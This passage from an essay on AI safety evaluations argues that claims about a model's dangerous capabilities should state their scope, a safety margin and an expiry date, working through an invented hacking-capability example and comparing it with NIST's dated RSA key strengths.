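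Tests, like findings, can go out of date. In reporting on Claude Sonnet 3.7, Anthropic said one biology test had become too easy for its results to rule out dangerous capabilities. Its report on the Claude 4 models didn't repeat the warning. None of this proves that the models were dangerous, and the companies may have had better reasons than they published. But readers couldn't tell when to stop relying on the conclusions.

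Academic papers often omit even more. *Frontier Lag* (Gringras and Salahshoor, 2026) identified 18,574 papers published between January 2022 and April 2026 that evaluated language models. Most of the fields covered were ordinary ones, such as medicine, law and education. Only 18.4% of the papers examined in full text gave the date of the tests. Of those on reasoning models, which can work through a problem before answering, only 21.2% reported whether reasoning was on. About half of all abstracts drew conclusions about "AI" in general rather than the models tested.

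The typical paper also tested a model well behind the best one available at the time. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one scale, the median gap was 10.45 points, about 1.3 times the gap between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Opus 4.5. That figure relies on estimated test dates for most papers. Among the 746 scored papers that gave a date, the median gap was 3.52 points. Researchers who record the date may be more careful in other ways, so the true figure for the rest is uncertain.

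Gringras and Salahshoor show how small omissions can combine by supposing that nine choices, such as the prompt, the tools and the scaffold, each reduce a model's performance by 5%. If the effects multiply, the model performs at 0.95⁹, or 63%, of its full ability. If each choice reduces performance by 10%, the figure is 39%. Real choices interact, so these numbers are only illustrative. Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the tests, so they don't claim that the papers' conclusions are wrong. They propose a 13-item checklist for reporting which model researchers tested and how.

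### Why developers test and publish less than they could

Developers have some good reasons for limiting their tests. OpenAI explained in 2025 that it could improve and release models more often, so it needed automated tests that could keep up. It runs those tests on every covered model and adds slower work, such as laboratory studies and expert red-teaming, when its safety advisers ask for it. If a model stays below the warning level on the automated tests, the advisers may clear it without further study. This saves a lot of time, but if an automated test uses a poor scaffold, the advisers could clear a whole series of models before anyone looks more closely.

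Companies also can't specify every test in advance. Anthropic says AI is developing too quickly for it to specify in great detail which evaluations will show that a model has crossed a threshold. A policy that named today's best elicitation method might soon require testers to use an obsolete one, which is a good reason not to name a particular method. But a company can still record which method it used.

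Secrecy is sometimes justified too. Anthropic may remove material from its public reports to comply with the law, protect trade secrets, prevent harm or preserve someone's privacy. Publishing prompts that got a model to give useful instructions for a pathogen would be dangerous, and publishing an unusually effective new fine-tuning technique might be. The date of a test, the number of attempts and the skills of the assumed attacker are much less sensitive. The AI Security Institute published the cost of a successful attack by one of the most capable hacking models available, but did not explain how to repeat the attack.

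Outsiders can check some of what a company keeps secret. Anthropic says where it has redacted a Risk Report and shares the full version with at least 200 employees. It must get an outside review if a report covers models that can largely automate AI research and the redactions would keep readers from judging its conclusions. The reviewers see almost everything and publish their disagreements. For other reports, Anthropic aims for outside review or gets one when the trust that oversees the company requests it.

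Anthropic lets independent evaluators work inside the company. Its chief executive, Amodei (2026), writes in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that such evaluators should have access similar to an employee's, and proposes a law that would require such evaluators, along with risk assessments, testing and audits. An evaluator inside a company could ask for an old model to be retested as soon as a better method appeared, instead of waiting for the next report, but this would help only if the evaluator could also tell the public when a published finding no longer held.

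## How to write a claim with a scope, a margin and an expiry date

Suppose a developer finishes testing a hosted model's hacking ability on 1 February 2027. It wants to publish a claim that others can check, and to tell them when to stop relying on it. The table shows what that claim might contain, using an invented model and invented numbers. Time horizons follow METR's definition, with a 50% success rate.

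| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model version and access | Build 0115, tested without refusals or filters; users reach it only through the developer's servers |
| Task and threshold | Breaking into simulated company networks; a time horizon of 16 hours |
| Stated adversary | Up to five people with ordinary programming skills, three months and $50,000 |
| Methods and budget | Eight specialists for six weeks, with agent software, fine-tuning, 20 attempts per task and up to 100 million tokens per attempt |
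| Result | A time horizon of at most 2 hours (95% upper limit) |
| Margin | A factor of eight, or three doublings |
| Expiry date | 1 September 2027 |
| Events that end it early | A new build, stolen weights, or a published method that gets much more out of this model or a similar one |
| Response | Retest the model, or protect it within two months as though it had crossed the threshold |

Most readers will see only a sentence or two of the full claim, so those sentences have to include the date. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) contrasts a report that GPT-4o scored 68% in September 2024 with the statement that "large language models achieve 68%". The dated report stays true, but the general statement can become false as soon as someone releases a new model. The developer's summary could read, "In January 2027, eight specialists got build 0115 to complete hacking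 tasks of up to 2 hours. We expect that small amateur groups won't get it to complete 16-hour tasks before November, and we will retest the model or strengthen its safeguards starting in September."

### Model, task, methods and result

A product name doesn't identify a model precisely enough. *Auditing a Moving Target* (Facchini, 2026) tested how language models choose which start-ups to fund, repeating the tests over 13 months. A year after the September 2025 tests, providers had retired two of the four models and withdrawn a third from the service used for the tests. The fourth still had the same name, but its preference for founders from elite universities had shrunk by about a fifth. Facchini wants every response from a hosted model to identify the version that produced it. Only seven of the 40 studies that Iacono examined gave a precise version, though these studies may not be typical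 because Iacono chose them for variety.

To choose the task, Goemans and colleagues suggest starting with the easiest ways to cause unacceptable harm. If the model can't help with those, it is unlikely to help with harder ones. The claim should also specify whether a person worked with the model or the model worked alone, because an attacker who builds an agent may get further than one who asks questions in a chat window.

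Gringras and Salahshoor write that a capability claim without its methods is only a claim about one test set-up. Goemans and colleagues want independent reviewers to see the testers' report and transcripts of individual runs. Reviewers could then notice a broken tool or a token limit that cut the model off.

The budget should be in both dollars and tokens, because the same money buys more tokens over time. If the price of running the model halved every year, the extra tokens alone would double the horizon about every 20 months, based on AISI's figure of a 50% gain per doubling of tokens.

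The claim should also state the statistical upper limit on the measured rate. *R-BED* (Srivastava, 2026) gives an invented example about a customer-service agent that can issue refunds. The claim is that fewer than 10% of attempts to force an excessive refund would succeed. After 25 failed attempts, the upper limit on the success rate is 13.7%, so the claim is "unresolved". After 60 failed attempts, the limit is 6%, so the claim is supported.

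### The argument behind the claim

The table summarises a claim, but readers also need the reasons for believing it. Those reasons belong in a safety case, which the UK nuclear industry first adopted formally in 1965. According to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), engineers maintain a safety case from the start of development until they decommission the system.

Goemans and colleagues break down the claim that a model poses no unacceptable hacking risk into claims narrow enough for testers to support with evidence. The developer also lists "defeaters", specific reasons the argument might fail. One is that people who find a better elicitation method may have reasons to keep it secret. The list is a good starting point for deciding which events should end a claim early.

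Developers should also be less confident in a conclusion that depends on a long argument. Gilda and Gilda (2026), in *Position*, argue that a conclusion can't be more reliable than the weakest evidence it depends on. It can be much less reliable, since a developer who is 95% sure of each of five independent steps should be only about 77% sure of the conclusion. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, but suggest that later work assign probabilities.

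Barnett and Thiergart (2024), in *Declare and Justify*, want regulators to make developers publish and defend their assumptions, with outside experts reviewing the answers. They identify three for tests of existing models:

- the testers have considered every relevant way to cause harm;
- a model that fails the substitute task would also fail the dangerous one;
- the testers have elicited enough of the model's ability.

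They think a developer may be able to justify the assumption about elicitation, at least for misuse, by giving testers advantages that users lack, such as fine-tuning. They say regulation should stop development if the developer can't justify its assumptions.

That would be a very strict rule, since Barnett and Thiergart also say that nobody can currently justify many of these assumptions. A milder part of their proposal is easier to adopt, which is that a developer shouldn't draw conclusions beyond its test results if an assumption lacks support. In the invented example, a developer that had never compared its simulated networks with real ones could still report the 2-hour result, but couldn't claim that amateurs would stay below the threshold until November.

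### Calculating the expiry date

Let h be the upper limit on the model's time horizon, T the threshold, d the time in which better methods double the horizon of this fixed model, and r the time the developer needs to respond. Then

time until the model could reach the threshold = d × log₂(T / h)

length of the claim = d × log₂(T / h) − r

In the example, h is 2 hours and T is 16 hours, so the horizon has to double three times to reach T. The developer pessimistically assumes that d is 3 months, so this would take 9 months, until 1 November. The developer's response takes 2 months and has to be finished by then, so the claim lasts 7 months and expires on 1 September.

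The seven months start when the tests end. If the developer then takes two months to publish its report, readers can rely on the claim for only five months after that. The developer should also use the upper limit for h, the horizon. If its best estimate were 1.4 hours, using that instead would add about six weeks to the claim's period that the evidence doesn't support.

| Doubling time | Time until the threshold | Length of the claim |
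|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 3 months | 1 month |
| 2 months | 6 months | 4 months |
| 3 months | 9 months | 7 months |
| 6 months | 18 months | 16 months |
| 12 months | 36 months | 34 months |

Each extra month of doubling time makes the expiry date three months later. If the doubling time were below about 20 days, the model could reach the threshold before the developer finished responding, so no claim would be possible.

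The same formula can set the margin. For a claim to last L months, the horizon must be no more than

T / 2^((L + r) / d)

A 12-month claim would require a horizon of at most 38 minutes. A model with a 12-hour horizon is still below the threshold but could cross it in about five weeks, so the developer should already be protecting it as it would a dangerous model. Davidson and colleagues proposed this kind of protection in 2023 and called the margin a "safety buffer".

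The doubling time is the least reliable number in the calculation. Using AISI's 4.7-month trend would give a claim that expires after about 12 months, but that trend comes from comparing successive models. A doubling time of 4.7 months might be too short for a fixed model, because much of the improvement comes from training that a finished model never receives, or too long, because a badly tested model's results can improve very suddenly, as GPT-4 Turbo's did when Google retested it.

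A developer could get a better figure by keeping several old models and trying each new method on all of them. If a model's horizon rose from 2 to 3 hours in six months, its doubling time would be about 10 months. For a pessimistic figure, the developer should use the model that improved fastest. Barnett and Thiergart noted in 2024 that evaluators had no track record of capability forecasts, and these retests would start to build one. Until then, the developer should state in the claim that the 3 months is a judgement.

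### Ending a claim early

An expiry date allows for gradual improvement, but some events should end the claim immediately or bring its expiry date forward. Suppose someone publishes a method on 1 March that triples the model's horizon to 6 hours. Under the same assumptions, the model could reach the threshold in early May, so the claim would expire then instead of in September.

Goemans and colleagues suggest looking for such methods in new papers, developers' forums and AI agent leaderboards. They also want a written procedure for revising the safety case when circumstances change.

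Srivastava proposes a register in which each piece of evidence has a review date, an expiry date and a list of the components it depends on. When a component changes, the developer reconsiders only the evidence that depends on it. In the refund example, a small change to the prompt has no effect, a minor model update requires some retesting, and a major one invalidates the main result. Permission to run the system can't outlast the evidence behind it. Nobody has tested whether this works in practice, and the register doesn't yet account for many small changes adding up.

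*Dynamic safety cases for frontier AI* (Cârlan et al., 2024) proposes automating part of this work by attaching measurable indicators to the claims in a safety case, so that a change in an indicator alerts the developer to the part of the case that needs revising.

Facchini argues that auditors should repeat an audit when the model changes, rather than on a fixed timetable. That suits an audit of a hosted model's biases, which can change whenever the provider alters the model. A claim that a model lacks a capability also needs a timetable, because better elicitation can overturn the claim even if the model hasn't changed, and the people who have the better method may not announce it.

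A developer should plan its response before a claim ends. NIST's *Recommendation for Key Management*, the US standards agency's guidance on handling encryption keys, calls for a written plan for when someone steals a key. The plan identifies whom to notify, who will act and how they will replace the key. An AI developer's plan could name who will retest the model, who can tighten its filters, and who will tell customers and governments that the claim has ended.

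The response time should be realistic too. In *I've factored the RSA keys of a Certificate Authority…*, McPherrin (2026) describes a weak 512-bit key that the Netscape browser began trusting in March 1999. Researchers broke a key of that size later the same year, but Netscape didn't remove this key until 2002. If the AI developer needed even nine months to respond, its claim would expire on the day the tests ended.

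### The same claim for an open-weight model

If the developer publishes the weights, the model could still reach the threshold on 1 November, but the developer can no longer withdraw it or add filters. Other people have to respond instead, for example by strengthening the networks an attacker might target. If that takes six months, the warning has to go out by 1 May.

The stated adversary also has to include skilled people who modify the model and share the result. If a well-funded team could already get a 4-hour horizon from the model, it would be only two doublings from the threshold and could reach it by 1 August.

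A claim that expires soon is therefore a poor basis for releasing weights. Goemans and colleagues say the safety case for an open-weight model may need more foresight. One approach is to require the model to stay below the threshold until its marginal uplift becomes small. Suppose the developer expects that to take 24 months. The table shows the longest horizon the model could have at release.

| Doubling time | Doublings in 24 months | Longest horizon at release |
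|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 8 | Under 4 minutes |
| 6 months | 4 | 1 hour |
| 8 months | 3 | 2 hours |
| 12 months | 2 | 4 hours |

The 2-hour model would pass only if its doubling time were at least 8 months. If the doubling time is the pessimistic 3 months, the developer should keep the model hosted. The 24-month figure is also a guess about other people's models, and getting it wrong could do as much harm as getting the doubling time wrong.

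### Dated key strengths in cryptography

Cryptographers have been setting dates like these for years. The security of RSA, a widely used form of encryption, depends on how hard it is to factor a very large number, which means finding the two prime numbers that someone multiplied to make it. NIST estimates the strength of each key size in bits, and each extra bit doubles the work for an attacker. The table combines the 2020 edition of NIST's guidance with earlier dates from *NIST Security Strength Time Frames* (2012).

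| RSA key size | Estimated strength | Last date for protecting new data |
|---|---|---|
| 1,024 bits | At most 80 bits | End of 2010, or 2013 for users who accepted the risk |
| 2,048 bits | 112 bits | End of 2030 |
| 3,072 bits | 128 bits | None set |

NIST also tells users to choose a key that will be strong enough for as long as the data must stay secret. An attacker can copy an encrypted message today and decrypt it in 2035, and the sender can't get the copy back. If messages have to stay secret for ten years and the encryption method will be secure until 2030, the sender should have stopped using that method for them in 2020. Releasing a model's weights calls for the same kind of calculation.

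Two factoring records set in September 2026 test the dates. Since February 2020, the largest publicly factored RSA challenge number had been 829 bits long. On 3 September Eric Lu announced the factors of an 862-bit number, which *New RSA number factored* (Cook, 2026) equates to about 74 bits of strength. On 19 September Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, published the factors of an 896-bit number, found with Anthropic's Claude.

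The public evidence supports NIST's date for 1,024-bit keys. Almost 13 years after the final cutoff, the public record was still below that size, and by the usual formula a 1,024-bit key would take about 30 times as much work to break as the 896-bit one. Public records don't show what a government might have done in secret, so they don't prove that the date was early enough.

The record rose by 33 bits in six and a half years. A forecaster using that pace would have expected the next 34 bits to take until 2033, but they took 16 days. NIST's date held because it had a wide margin, not because anyone had predicted the jump.

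Attackers found other methods. In late September, Slashdot's *There's a New Way to Break RSA Encryption* (2026) relayed a report of a way to forge RSA signatures without factoring the key, using far less computing. In November, *Google DeepMind's AI Agents Make 1024-Bit RSA Keys Cheaper to Attack* (Kovacs, 2026) reported cheaper ways to forge signatures and to factor keys of that size, but described 2,048-bit keys as still secure. NIST had warned in its guidance that its strength estimates covered only known methods and that new attacks could leave some systems "completely insecure".

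NIST has also moved a date for practical reasons. Its guidance had projected ending the use of public-key methods with 112 bits of strength, including 2,048-bit RSA, at the start of 2031. A later draft, in a copy circulated by NAESB, discourages them after 2030 but allows them until 2035, citing the need to move to methods that resist quantum computers. Encryption Consulting reports that NIST hadn't finalised the draft by mid-2026. The extension may spare organisations from replacing their encryption twice, but it isn't evidence that the old keys will stay secure for longer.

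AI developers can't copy everything about this system. Someone who needs more protection can usually choose a longer key, and doubling an RSA key from 1,024 to 2,048 bits multiplies the attacker's work by about four billion. A developer has no similar way to add a margin to a finished model. Cryptographers also keep testing their estimates. Nadia Heninger, a member of the team behind the 829-bit record, told SciTechDaily that regular records are needed to update recommended key sizes.

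### Objections to expiry dates

An exact date can make a guess look like a measurement. Goemans and colleagues chose a qualitative limit on risk partly because a number would suggest more rigour than anyone can currently achieve. Iacono likewise declines to estimate a general rate at which findings about AI go out of date. The developer can reduce this problem by publishing the formula, its assumptions and the range of possible dates. Readers who think 3 months is too optimistic can then use 2 and stop relying on the claim after 4 months. Without a date, many readers would take the finding as permanent. A date also sets a deadline for action, even if the forecast behind it is rough.

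Developers might also renew their claims automatically. Gilda and Gilda expect that some teams would rerun a benchmark just to make the result look recent. They propose limiting how much each type of evidence can be trusted, however recent it is. That helps with weak evidence but doesn't stop a developer from repeating a good test with old methods. In the example, the old methods would give 2 hours again in September, and so another 7-month claim. By the end of that claim, 14 months after the first tests, the pessimistic assumption implies a horizon of about 51 hours, more than three times the threshold. A developer should therefore be allowed to extend the date only if it retests with the best methods published since the last test.

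Retesting costs money and takes skilled people away from newer models. Iacono says repeating a study after every release would be expensive and often unnecessary, and that the effort should depend on the stakes and on how sensitive the claim is to change. A developer could first try a new method on a few tasks slightly too hard for the model, and repeat the full evaluation only if the model does much better. Much of the work is developing the method, which the developer needs for its new models anyway. The developer can also let a claim lapse when it withdraws a hosted model, if nobody has stolen the weights. An open-weight model needs retesting for longer, but outsiders can share the work.

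The hardest objection is that a sudden new method can make any forecast useless. *The AI Evaluability Gap* (2026) notes that evidence about AI often loses its value in jumps. If someone published a method tomorrow that made the example model eight times as capable, the September date would be irrelevant. The developer would learn of the problem only if it was watching for new methods, and the model could remain dangerous for the two months the response takes. For a hosted model, the best remedy is to shorten that response. A developer that has already built and tested stricter filters might switch them on within a day. An open-weight model has no similar remedy, so anyone who publishes the weights has to accept the risk of such a jump at release.
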